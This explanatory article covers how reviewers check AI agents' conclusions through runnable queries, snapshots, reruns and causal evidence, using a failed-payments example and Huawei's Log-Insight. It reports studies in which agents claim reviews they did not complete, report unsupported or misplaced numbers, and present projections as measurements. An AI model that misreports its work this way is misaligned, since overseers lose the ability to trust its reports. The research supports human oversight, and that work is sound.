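# How people check the conclusions of AI agents: reproducible findings, runnable checks and human oversight of automated diagnosis

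## What it takes to check an agent's conclusion

An AI agent is a system, usually a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps using software tools such as a command line, a database or a browser. Companies and researchers now give agents questions that used to take a specialist hours, such as why a service failed, whether a program has a security hole, or what a set of measurements shows. The agent investigates on its own and reports a conclusion, called a finding. A person, called the reviewer, decides whether to accept the finding, usually without having watched the work. The reviewer can rerun a command, read the record of what the agent did, weigh the evidence, or ask someone else to repeat the investigation, and a finding can pass one of these checks and fail another.

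### Failed payments in an online shop

Suppose payments begin to fail in an online shop. An alarm goes off, and the engineer on duty starts an agent that can read the shop's logs (records that programs write of their own activity), settings and software release history.

The agent works in a loop. It makes a tool call, such as a query for all payment errors since two o'clock, and the tool returns a few hundred lines, mostly timeouts. The model writes some reasoning about that output and picks the next call. It learns from the release history that version 12 of the payment service went live shortly before the first errors. It compares the settings of versions 11 and 12 and finds that version 12 keeps data in memory without an upper limit. It then checks the memory readings and finds that they are rising. After some minutes it stops and reports that version 12 caused the failed payments and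 that the shop should go back to version 11.

The fault is realistic. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that help run online services, describes nearly the same case. Memory fills up, the program stalls while it clears space, slow payment calls make the checkout retry, and the retries add traffic until the service misses its targets. The alarm is only a symptom. The survey defines the root cause as the earliest condition in the chain that an operator could have acted on, which here is the release. Restarting a server might restore payments for a while, but it would leave the fault in place.

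The engineer receives a report of a few paragraphs, perhaps with some quoted log lines, and cannot reread everything behind it. According to *Log-Insight* (Garcia-Hernandez, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a single 30-minute incident at Huawei can produce over two million log lines. The paper's system condenses these into a ranked list of possible causes. In ten runs on each of 11 past incidents, it placed the right cause among the top three over 90% of the time. In five of the incidents, though, the right cause did not reliably come first, so the engineer still has to choose. The report also lists the exact log patterns and statistics it is based on, which she can test with her own query.

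This division of labour is usual. The agents in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) also fetch logs themselves, and an engineer then judges their root-cause report. Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, fourteen only advise, six investigate but cannot change anything, and two can alter the running service.

### Claims, checks, transcripts and oracles

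An agent's report contains many claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a checkable statement within the agent's account of its work. For example, "Version 12 caused the failed payments" is a much harder claim to check than "Version 12 went live at two o'clock."

A runnable check is a command, query or program that a reviewer can execute to test one stated claim. It returns a verdict, which is a pass, a failure or a value. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) call whatever the tool runs the "artefact", and their main point is that the verdict applies only to the artefact. For example, a database returns the correct result for the query it runs, even if someone wrote the wrong query.

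An agent's transcript records its messages, tool calls and tool outputs in order. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) separates the plan and the report, which the agent wrote, from the log of tool calls it executed. The reasoning between calls is also text the agent wrote. It may help a reviewer follow the investigation, but only the calls and their outputs show what happened.

An oracle is an automatic test that distinguishes a right result from a wrong one. Without one, according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* by Barr, Harman and colleagues, a human has to determine whether the observed behaviour is correct. The shop has a good oracle for its symptom, since payments either go through or they don't, but it has none for the cause. Even a recovery after the return to version 11 would not establish the cause, because the restart involved could have emptied the memory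 by itself.

### Four questions about a finding

A reviewer can put four separate questions to a finding:

1. Did the agent do what it says it did?
2. Does the result recur when someone repeats the procedure?
3. Does the check test the claim?
4. Does the evidence support the conclusion?

In the shop's case, the answer to each of these questions can be yes while the answer to the next is no. Suppose the agent reports that servers running version 12 logged 412 failed payments. The transcript shows that it ran a query and got 412, so it did what it says. The engineer reruns the query and gets 530, because the query asks for "the last thirty minutes", which is now a different period. She fixes the time window, runs the query against a saved copy of the logs, and gets 412 every time. Then she notices that the query counts every error those servers wrote, including failed address lookups, so it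 doesn't test a claim about payments. She narrows it to payments and gets 390, close enough to the reported figure. Finally, she looks at the servers still running version 11 and finds payments failing there at the same rate, because the bank that processes the cards is down. The release did go out and payments on version 12 did fail, but the agent was wrong to conclude that the release caused the failures.

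Agents commonly report work they did not do. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared the final reports with the transcripts. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had appeared in any tool output. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not read every file by this standard. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report misled the reader, either by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the gap. The exact rates will date, since the tested models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, already have successors. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects planted in the files at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. Users also encounter this problem in their own work. In one complaint in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026),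 an agent reported that it had updated 15 files when it had updated only 14.

A check that tests something other than the claim is harder to notice, because it can pass even when the claim is wrong. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numbers by hand in papers that research agents had written. About four in five of the numbers without proper support did appear in the agent's files, but they came from a different experiment, metric or run than the one the paper named. The obvious automatic check, which looks for the reported value anywhere in the output, accepted 87–95% of these misplaced numbers because it doesn't test whether the value came from the source the paper named.

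Yang and colleagues illustrate the gap between evidence and conclusion with a real coding session. A user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and wrote, "This ensures tables exist." Anyone comparing the agent's report with the changed files would have found the edit. But the routine the new code called discarded every instruction it received, because each one began with a comment, so the user restarted the server and got the same errors.

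A no to one of the four questions is a reason to look further, but it does not make the conclusion false. An agent that skipped half the settings files may still be right about version 12. Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured this for their own automatic checker, which certifies a number only when the surrounding text points to the right source. Human annotators could trace 92% of the claims it certified, but they could also trace 57% of the claims it declined to certify in one sample and 72% in another. Treating a failed check as a refutation would therefore throw out a lot of sound work.

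### Reproduction, replication and correctness

People use the word "reproduce" to mean different things. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same input data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data.

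The shop's engineer reproduces the finding if she runs the agent's query on the saved logs and gets the same number. She would replicate it by installing version 12 on a test copy of the shop, sending it new traffic, and seeing whether payments fail again.

A conclusion can be reproducible and still be wrong. The National Academies point out that rerunning code with an undetected error can return the same wrong result. For example, if the agent's query reads the log times in the wrong time zone, the errors will appear to start just after the release on every rerun. A successful replication does not guarantee that the original result is correct, and a single failed replication does not refute it.

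Studies of research done by people give some idea of how often findings pass different kinds of check. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, April 2026) started from 600 papers and found available data for only 24%. Of the 143 papers tested, about 54% reproduced precisely and about 74% at least approximately, meaning within 15% of the original effect or within 0.05 of the original p-value. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) sets these figures beside two companion studies. Where the original data and code were both available, approximate reproduction rose to 91%. When independent analysts chose their own reasonable methods for the same data, 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion. When teams collected new data for 164 papers, 49% of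 the results replicated. A further analysis found these measures only weakly related to one another, so a reviewer can infer rather little from a clean rerun about how a finding would do against new data.

### Where checkable reports come from

The idea that a report should include the means to check it is much older than AI agents. Bug reports, for example, ideally include "steps to reproduce", a list of actions that makes the fault appear on someone else's machine. *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues, 2010) surveyed developers and users of Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla and analysed 466 responses. Most developers found such steps helpful, along with test cases and stack traces (lists of the function calls in progress when the program failed), but users found these items the hardest to provide.

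A second origin of these practices is documentation. *Literate Programming* (Donald Knuth, 1984) describes a system called WEB, in which the programmer writes a single file that mixes explanation and code. One tool, WEAVE, turns the file into a readable document, and another, TANGLE, turns it into a program the computer can run. Because both come from one file, the explanation and the program stay together. The notebooks in which data analysts now combine text, code and results follow the same idea. But a programmer can still write a wrong explanation above a correct line of code.

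*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) introduced statcheck, a program that checks statistical tests in published articles using only the numbers printed there. Articles usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that depends on the sample size) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. The first two determine the third, so statcheck recomputes the p-value and compares it with the printed one, allowing for rounding. For example, an article may report *t*(28) = 2.0 with *p* < .05, although a value of exactly 2.0 gives *p* = .055. Since 2.0 could be rounded from anything between 1.95 and 2.05, *p* could be anywhere from .0498 to .0613, so statcheck accepts the result.

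In a check of more than 250,000 p-values, statcheck found at least one inconsistency in half of the papers that used significance tests. In one paper in eight, an inconsistency was large enough that it may have changed the statistical conclusion. The program detected only 67.5% of the results that people had extracted by hand, mostly because it skips tables and unusual formats. It also cannot identify which of the three numbers (the test statistic, the degrees of freedom or the p-value) is wrong, or assess whether the experiment was sound. Still, *How Transparent and Reproducible Are Studies That Use Animal Models*, a review of opioid addiction research, cites evidence that running statcheck during peer review reduces errors.

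### What agents change

Agents can produce findings faster than people can check them. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a field or topic but no scientific ideas, and told them to make progress and not stop. The subscriptions cost 800 dollars a month. Within weeks the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers, including 22 complete drafts, and the two researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, so they cannot simply discard the rest. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once. According to the repository itself, as cited by Eigner and colleagues, about 42% of the main results had versions written for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, so more than half need some other kind of review.

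The reports also read well whether they are right or wrong. Yang and colleagues annotated 435 work reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. A colleague who has only half checked something will often hedge, or hesitate when asked, but an agent's report may sound confident throughout, so readers can't tell from the wording which claims need a second look.

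People lack the time to read everything an agent produces. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Among respondents who save time by using AI, 46% spend over a quarter of the time saved checking its output. They also note that when an agent investigates alone, the engineer who opens its report may be the first person to look at the evidence. Older practices did not have this problem, because peer review assumes that an author has already checked the work and answers for it, and a user who files a bug report has usually seen the program fail.

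## Reproducing a finding from logs, commands and saved data

The material an agent attaches to its report determines how much of the finding a reviewer can test independently. Some agents attach nothing, and a few attach a working copy of everything they used. Six common forms of evidence are described below, starting with the one that lets the reviewer test the least.

### From a summary to a packaged environment

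The shop's engineer can check a summary, such as "version 12 caused the failed payments", only against what she already knows. She can reject it if nobody released version 12 that day. Otherwise she has to trust the agent or redo the investigation.

Someone checking the agent's conclusion can search the logs for a line it quotes. If the agent quotes a timeout from 14:07:31 and they find that line, they know the agent did not make it up, but not how typical it is. Among two million lines, they could find one to support almost any explanation, and a single timeout on version 12 doesn't show how many payments timed out on version 11 in the same minute.

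A full transcript shows whether the agent did the work it claims to have done. It also includes the searches that found nothing, which reports tend to leave out. But a transcript takes a long time to read, and it contains only what the recording software kept. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on invented compliance and data-repair cases. Where the agent's decision changed between runs, the software had replaced the tool outputs in the logs with empty lists, so nobody could use those logs to judge whether the evidence supported the decisions.

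If the agent gives the command it ran, the engineer can run it again herself. This rules out invented or miscopied output, provided the data hasn't changed since. On a live system the data may well have changed, so a different number, like her 530 instead of 412, could mean either that the agent made a mistake or that the data is newer.

Saving a snapshot, a frozen copy of the data, along with the command removes that doubt. If the same query on the same saved logs returns a different number, the reported number is wrong. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that diagnose cloud failures, uses snapshots so that the same query returns the same result for every agent. But a snapshot can only be used to check claims about the data it contains. If the agent saved the payment service's logs and nothing from the bank, no query on the snapshot will show whether the bank was down.

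A packaged environment adds the software the command needs, at the versions the agent used. This rules out differences between the agent's machine and the reviewer's. The package also preserves any errors in that software.

Docker is the usual packaging tool, but it does less than people often think. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) distinguishes the image, a frozen copy of a program with its libraries and settings, from the Dockerfile, the short recipe for building that image. Keeping the image preserves the environment, but images are large, tied to one type of processor and hard to inspect, so many projects publish only the Dockerfile. Rebuilding from a Dockerfile can succeed to three degrees. The new image may match the old one bit for bit, it may contain the same components at the same versions, or the build may merely finish without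 an error.

Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, sampled 2,000 GitHub repositories with a Dockerfile, a recipe for building a software image, and could build an image from only 56% of them. Of those, 2.7% produced a bit-for-bit identical image on a second build. Changing the build settings raised this to about 21%. Some of the remaining differences came from leftover logs and caches, which may not matter to a reviewer. Others came from recipes that specify the latest version of a component instead of a particular one, and these differences can change a result.

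### The parts of a runnable check

A command on its own doesn't tell the reviewer what she should see. A good runnable check has five parts:

1. **One claim.** "Payments on version 12 failed more often than payments on version 11" is a single claim. "Version 12 caused the outage and affected 412 customers" is two, and if the check fails, the reviewer can't tell which one is wrong.
2. **Fixed data and a fixed time window.** The check names the snapshot and gives the start and end times, with the time zone.
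3. **Read-only access.** A reviewer should not have to study a command for side effects before she dares to run it. A check that changes the data may also give a different answer the second time.
4. **The expected output.** This includes how far the result may differ from the reported value, and roughly how long the command takes.
5. **The output that would refute the claim.** For the claim about the two versions, this would be an equal or higher failure rate on version 11.

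People tend to leave out the result that would refute the finding. A query that counts errors on version 12 will return a positive number in almost any incident, so it seems to support the finding whatever the cause was. Writing down the refuting result beforehand forces whoever writes the check to notice this.

Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, asked authors to fill in a form listing, for every figure and table, the command that produces it, the expected output, the tolerance and the running time. They illustrate the form with an invented paper whose table reports errors of 0.80 and 0.60 for two models, with a tolerance of 0.001. The command runs successfully but prints 0.64 and 0.36. The mismatch is obvious because the form states the expected values. The printed values are the squares of the reported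 ones, so the program probably left out a square root.

### Checking a Log-Insight report

Log-Insight, Huawei's system for ranking the possible causes of an incident, works in six stages:

1. It draws a random sample of 10,000 log lines to learn their format, then a second sample weighted towards errors.
2. It works out which column holds the error code or the success flag. Rules that engineers have written for the service, such as "flag F means failure", take precedence.
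3. It groups lines that differ only in details such as a customer number.
4. It shrinks columns that carry little information. For example, it reduces a column of unique request numbers to one sample value.
5. It compares the error lines with the success lines.
6. A language model turns the resulting statistics into a ranked list of possible causes.

The fifth stage produces the checkable figures. Log-Insight flags a value *v*, such as a server address or a software version, when both of these conditions hold:

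P(*v* | error) > 0.01

P(*v* | error) / (P(*v* | success) + ε) > 3

P(*v* | error) is the share of error lines that contain the value, and P(*v* | success) is the share of success lines that do. So the value has to appear in more than 1% of error lines and be more than three times as common in error lines as in success lines. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

Every report has a section called "Forensic Evidence" that lists each flagged value with its two percentages and their ratio. The program copies these figures from the fifth stage, so the language model cannot reword them. According to Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues, an engineer can confirm them in ClickHouse, the database that stores the logs, in under 30 seconds.

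In one incident with 1,000 log lines, Log-Insight flagged the client version 12.11.30.303, which appeared in 26.5% of the error lines and in none of the success lines. The published example gives only percentages. Suppose that 200 of the lines were errors and 800 were successes. With an invented table name and time window, the check could look like this:

```sql
SELECT
    flag,
    count() AS log_lines,
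    countIf(clientVersion = '12.11.30.303') AS with_version
FROM incident_snapshot
WHERE timestamp >= toDateTime('2026-01-14 03:00:00', 'UTC')
  AND timestamp <  toDateTime('2026-01-14 03:30:00', 'UTC')
GROUP BY flag
```

The query splits the lines by the success flag, counts each group, and counts how many lines in each group carry the suspect version. It returns:

| flag | log_lines | with_version |
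|---|---|---|
| F (failure) | 200 | 53 |
| T (success) | 800 | 0 |

Both reported figures are right, since 53 of 200 is 26.5% and 0 of 800 is 0%. The engineer can also work out that, with 53 errors, the version would have to appear in at least 71 of the 800 success lines (8.9%) to bring the ratio below three and overturn the flag. It appeared in none, so a few miscounted lines wouldn't change the result.

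The table also shows that 147 of the 200 errors came from other versions. Log-Insight's conclusion was "version 12.11.30.303 responsible for 26.5% of errors", but the query shows only that the version was present in those errors. Other evidence is needed to establish whether it caused them.

An engineer who runs such a query on the full logs may get slightly different percentages, because Log-Insight calculates its figures from samples that deliberately include extra errors. She would need the sample itself to match the figures exactly. If the sample isn't available, the report should state a tolerance.

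Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues scored the system by mean reciprocal rank. A run scores 1 if the right cause comes first in the list, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and 0 if it is missing. The average over 110 runs on 11 incidents was 0.790, and the right cause was missing from the list in four runs. A second language model did the scoring. A human expert rescored a fifth of the runs and agreed with the model's rank over 90% of the time.

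The statistics helped most where the logs were large. On an incident with 3.54 million rows, Log-Insight scored 0.95, while the same kind of language model given randomly selected log lines scored 0.25. On an incident with 1,325 rows, Log-Insight scored 0.88 and the model with random lines scored 0.80. In some of the poorer runs, the fifth stage flagged the right signal, but the language model ranked it below a more interesting explanation. An engineer who reads the evidence section as well as the conclusion might catch this.

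Huawei's operators consistently named the checkable statistics as the main reason they came to use the system. No control group received the same reports without the evidence, so this feedback can't separate the effect of the evidence from that of other benefits, such as getting an answer in half a minute. Outsiders can't repeat the evaluation because Huawei keeps the logs and the code confidential.

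### Rerunning the check and rerunning the agent

An engineer who doubts a finding can rerun the query or the agent. Rerunning the query tests one claim about the data, while rerunning the agent tests whether it reaches the same conclusion, since it may choose different queries and read different logs. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) points out that replaying an agent's old commands tests only the commands, so finding out whether the agent would repeat a mistake requires a model to make the decision again.

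Someone reproducing an agent's finding also has to decide what counts as the same result, because runs that reach the same decision can take different steps. Khatchadourian ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 data-repair cases. It made the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, a trade record with a negative price, all three runs decided to quarantine the record, but only one also called a tool that refers the case to a human.

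When a vendor reports perfect agreement between reruns, the number of reruns also matters, because eight matching runs are stronger evidence of consistency than three. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that *k* independent runs all agree is 0.9^*k* + 0.1^*k*, which is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight.

Agreement between runs is some evidence of correctness. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested agents built on four models, running each agent ten times on each of 200 questions that require combining facts from several articles. An agent was right 82–87% of the time on questions where it took at most two different routes over its ten runs, compared with 41–65% where it took four or more. Part of this gap exists because easy questions produce both agreement and correct answers.

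However, the agents were consistent but wrong on 5.5–10% of the questions, so taking the majority answer of three runs improved accuracy by two percentage points at most. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed worked better for three of the models. Their accepted answers were right 87–88% of the time, but around four in ten questions were left unanswered. For the fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, unanimous answers were right 73.4% of the time, hardly better than the 72.2% for a single run.

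Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, a study of how agents reproduce machine learning experiments, use a simple formula that explains why repetition has this limit:

*Y* = μ + *D* + ε

*Y* is the result of one run, and μ is the average result of following the procedure as specified. *D* is the shift caused by departing from that procedure, such as by using the wrong settings, and ε is random variation. Averaging many runs shrinks ε but not *D*, which is the same in every run. In the shop example, an agent that never checks the bank's status could run ten times and blame version 12 in all ten of its runs.

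Newer models may make the problem worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared models' answers with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers. Across 74,944 samples, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on, in all ten comparisons. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested an older model, GPT-4.1, on graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. An engineer has good reason to look closer when repeated runs of an agent disagree, but she should still check the logs when they agree.

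### Why reruns fail

A rerun can also fail to reproduce a correct finding. Chawla and Koul (2026) write in *Chronicle* that agent failures are hard to reproduce because the model's answers vary, its tools read data that keeps changing, and a new run rarely takes the same path through a long task. Their remedy is to record each unpredictable value as it enters the run, then feed the same values back in during the replay.

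The model's answers vary even at temperature 0, which should make it always pick the most likely next word. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), this happens because computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can change slightly with the order of the additions and the number of other requests the provider is processing at the same time. A model that ran alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed (the number from which a program generates its random choices) replayed exactly.

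Replaying recorded commands doesn't involve running the model again, but the results can still differ from the original run. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated phone, email and music apps for testing agents. They compared everything the commands printed, every change to the databases and the final test verdict. Only 42 runs matched the original. When they also reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 matched.

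Most of the mismatches were harmless. In 25 of the 29 runs that failed at first, the printed text differed only in the expiry of a login token, a string of characters that an app uses to confirm that the user has logged in. Liu and Lu let these runs continue, and 24 of them ended with the same database contents and verdict as the original, so a reviewer who compared only text would have rejected 24 good replays. In the other four runs, the printed output and verdict matched but the database contents differed, which a reviewer who compared only verdicts would have missed.

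A replay can pass all three comparisons and still differ from the original in something nobody compared. Liu and Lu rebuilt a run that had logged in 20 times, once with the random resets and once without. Both copies matched the original, but the 20 logins had produced 20 different tokens without the resets and the same token every time with them. A short program then logged out and tried to keep using the first token. This worked in the copy without resets but failed in the other, where logging out had cancelled the only token.

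Log queries most often fail because the logs no longer exist. Companies delete old logs to save space, so a query that counted 53 errors in January may count none in June. That result looks the same as a refutation, so the worked query above also counts all the lines in the time window. If that total is also zero, the data is missing and the check neither confirms nor refutes the finding.

Random sampling causes a similar problem. A log pattern that occurs once in 10,000 lines will be absent from a random sample of 10,000 lines about 37% of the time. Log-Insight's second, error-weighted sample reduces this risk, but Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues still list very rare error patterns as a source of variation between runs. Saving the sample, or the random seed that produced it, lets others repeat the calculation on the same lines.

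Finally, the reviewer's machine may lack software that the check needs. Programs rely on other people's packages, which rely on further packages. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026) compares the packages that coding agents declared for software they had written, the packages the installer then added, and the packages the program loaded when it ran. These sets can differ a lot. For example, a Python project that declares only pandas, a common data-analysis package, ends up with six packages installed.

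Agents often declared packages the program never used or left out ones it needed. Different agents given the same task agreed on as little as 7% of their packages, and a single agent rarely chose the same set twice. An agent's list of requirements is therefore a weak guide to what its check needs. Running the check once on a clean machine before sending it is a better test.

### Reproducing research results

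The most thorough measurements of how far released material helps a reviewer come from research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined what the developers of 24 automated research systems had made public. Twenty (83%) had released their code and 17 (71%) their prompts, but only nine (38%) had released random seeds or records of their runs. At least 11 systems therefore had public code but no seeds or run records, which a reviewer needs to retrace a particular result. The survey did not involve running the code, so the share of systems that someone could reproduce may be lower.

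Dong and colleagues had an agent run code for all 36 papers accepted at STAI-X 2026, a machine learning conference. The agent had up to 30 minutes for each of 133 figures and tables. It got fresh output for 48 of them and failed on 85. The agent judged that 68 of the 85 failures gave no reason to ask the authors for anything, often because the full experiment would have taken too long or the authors had said in advance that they could share only part of the data. Three of the 48 successful runs did need a correction or an explanation, because the output was incomplete or didn't match the paper.

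After human review, the organisers contacted authors about 20 issues in ten papers. Fourteen of the issues concerned missing code. The organisers eventually closed all 20, but for six of them the agent had recommended closure after confirming only that the missing code was now there, without fully reproducing the result.

The forms that authors filled in affected what the agent found. Dong and colleagues repeated the audit three times on 39 figures and tables from the ten papers. The agent asked for action on 22, 25 and 21 of these items with the completed forms, and on 28, 29 and 27 with blank forms. The completed forms therefore spared authors some requests, though the counts varied between runs with both kinds of form. A completed form could also hide a problem. In all three runs, the agent followed one form's instruction to assemble a table from saved results and did not investigate further.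 In one run with a blank form, it traced the numbers back to the program that had generated the data and found that the program used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

ReproBridge tests whether better packaging of a paper's code helps agents reproduce its results. Wang and colleagues had an agent work through each paper's code once and save what it learned as a package containing repaired code, instructions for setting up the software, scripts that start each experiment, and a guide that explains the choices made. Other agents then tried to reproduce 1,029 results from 36 papers, starting from either the original code or the package.

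Five people first ran each experiment independently. To count as reproduced, the agent's number had to fall within about three standard deviations of their average, or within 1% of it if that range was wider. A separate agent also checked that the number came from a real run of the right experiment.

| Model | Success from original code | Success from the package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% |
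| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% |
| Average | 76.4% | 92.6% |

The weaker models gained most, which suggests that much of the skill in reproducing a result is guessing what the paper left out. These rates overstate how reproducible machine learning papers are, because the test used only results that the human team had already reproduced. The team started with 1,463 results. They could not run 17% of them, and for another 12.5% they got numbers that did not fit the published ones.

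Some repairs fixed errors that an ordinary rerun would have repeated. For one paper, the released code silently gave all 10,000 test images the same label. An agent using this code measured a loss (a score for prediction error) of 8.898, while the paper reported 2.303. With the repaired code, the agent got 2.288.

A smaller test with Claude Sonnet 5 on 12 papers compared the package with an alternative that is easier to produce, a folder of code, scripts and logs left over from somebody else's attempt. The success rate was 73.9% with the original code, 81.2% with the leftover folder and 93.0% with the package. Removing any one part of the package lowered the success rate by 3.1 to 5.2 percentage points. Removing the repaired code had the largest effect, and removing the starting scripts had the smallest.

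Matching numbers turned out to be poor evidence by themselves. In one evaluation, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 869 matching results from the original code, but the checking agent rejected 173 of them because the model had, for example, copied a value or measured something else. With the package, the checking agent rejected only 6 of 938. In another case, an agent timed part of a job at 32.5 seconds, projected 206 seconds for the full job, and reported the projection as a measurement. Two people reviewed 818 outcomes by hand and found 39 invalid ones, 8 of which the checking agent had missed.

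Across the four models, the packages turned 813 failures into successes but also turned 136 successes into failures, in some cases because the package itself contained a wrong choice. Building a package cost about $140 per paper in model usage. At the savings Wang and colleagues measured, the three Claude models would have to reproduce the whole set of papers 8 to 13 times to recover that cost. The expense can make sense for a study that many groups will build on, but a fixed query and a saved copy of the logs are probably enough for an incident report that one engineer reads once.

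## Whether the evidence supports the diagnosis

The query on Huawei's logs confirmed that client version 12.11.30.303 appeared in 26.5% of the error lines and in none of the success lines, but the same incident has at least two other possible causes.

One other possible cause is a group of servers. Log-Insight also flagged the server address 10.140.111.13, which appeared in 15.3% of the error lines and in no success lines, and its report attributed the errors to a range of eight neighbouring addresses as well as to the version. Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues do not report how much the version and the addresses overlap in the logs. If every request from that version happened to go to those eight servers, a fault in the servers could produce the same percentages even if the version worked correctly. The database is another possible cause. The one raw error line in the published example contains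 a return code that Huawei's engineers have defined as a database timeout, and a slow database can make any version fail on any server.

The other 73.5% of the errors came from other versions, and not all of the 26.5% can be attributed to this version. In the earlier invented example of 200 errors and 800 successes, the other versions failed on 147 of 947 lines, or 15.5%. At that rate, about 8 of the suspect version's 53 lines would have been errors anyway. The version could therefore have caused about 45 errors, or 22% of the total.

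### From association to cause

A reviewer needs four premises to conclude that something found in the errors caused them: the suspected cause came before the failures, failures were rarer where it was absent, a chain of observations connects it to the symptom, and changing it changes the outcome. She can test each one separately.

Timing is the easiest evidence to test. If payments were already failing before version 12 went live, the release did not start the failures. But an event that came before a failure did not necessarily cause it, because many harmless things also happen before a failure. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can name the faulty component, the time the fault began and the reason, using 335 failures from three companies' systems. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, ran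 an agent on this benchmark with a five-step procedure, one step of which favoured whichever suspect had become abnormal earliest. When they deleted only that rule, the agent solved a net eight more cases, though they do not claim that the gain is statistically significant. Infrequent measurements also hide the order of events. If a monitor records one reading a minute, a fault that spreads in seconds seems to begin everywhere at once.

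A comparison group consists of requests that the suspected cause did not affect. In the shop, these were the payments on version 11, and they failed at the same rate because the bank was down. For the Huawei incident, the engineer would count errors and successes for each combination of version and server. If other versions fail on the eight servers and work elsewhere, the servers are the more likely cause. If the suspect version ran only on those servers, the logs contain no comparison, and she has to create one by sending requests from that version to a healthy server.

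Many test cases make this step look easier than it is. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in most older benchmark cases the faulty service shows the strongest symptom, so a simple correlation finds it. In a real incident, the service with the strongest symptom may only be passing on a failure from another service.

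A traced path accounts for every step between the fault and the symptom. For version 12, the engineer would want an observation for each link, from the rising memory to the checkout's retries. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, checked whether agents can reconstruct such paths. For 500 incidents in a practice system, they drew a graph with the affected services as points and the steps by which the fault spread as arrows. They then collected 5,000 agent runs and scored the points and the arrows separately with the same formula:

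F1 = 2 × (items in both graphs) / (items in the agent's graph + items in the true graph)

Suppose the fault spread from the database to orders, then to payments, then to the checkout. An agent that lists all four services but draws an arrow from each of the other three straight to the checkout scores 1 on services. On arrows it scores 2 × 1 / (3 + 3), or 0.33, because only the arrow from payments is right. Lu and colleagues found that agents had more trouble with the arrows than with the services, even when they had named the right source. The paper cites a similar gap from OpenRCA 2.0, a 2026 benchmark that adds verified paths to the labelled causes, where 76.0% of agents identified a correct root-cause service but only 61.5% followed a verified path.

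An intervention tests a suspected cause most directly, provided it changes only one thing. Rolling the whole shop back to version 11 also restarts every server. The engineer can separate the two effects by restarting all the servers but putting only half of them back on version 11. If memory use climbs again on the version 12 half and stays flat on the version 11 half, the restart cannot explain the difference.

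### How a benchmark measures evidence closure

An investigation reaches evidence closure when the agent has named the right cause and collected every observation needed to justify it. To measure this, evaluators must know the true cause and list the required observations in advance. *Cloud-OpsBench* does both by creating the failures itself in two practice applications, OnlineBoutique with 11 services and TrainTicket with 41. Both run on Kubernetes, a system that spreads an application's many small programs across a group of machines and restarts or moves them when they fail.

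Each case goes through four stages:

1. **Injection.** A language model turns a description of a fault into a plan of commands. A second agent restores the system to a clean state, confirms that it is healthy, and applies the plan.
2. **Verification.** A third agent checks that the fault is active and that the expected symptom has appeared. This can fail because Kubernetes works around many faults. For example, barring a program from one machine does nothing if the program can start on another. After three failed corrections, the case is dropped.
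3. **Freezing.** The builders run 12 diagnostic tools on the broken system, with all the arguments that make sense for the case, and store the outputs. A snapshot holds 599 outputs on average for OnlineBoutique and 1,708 for TrainTicket.
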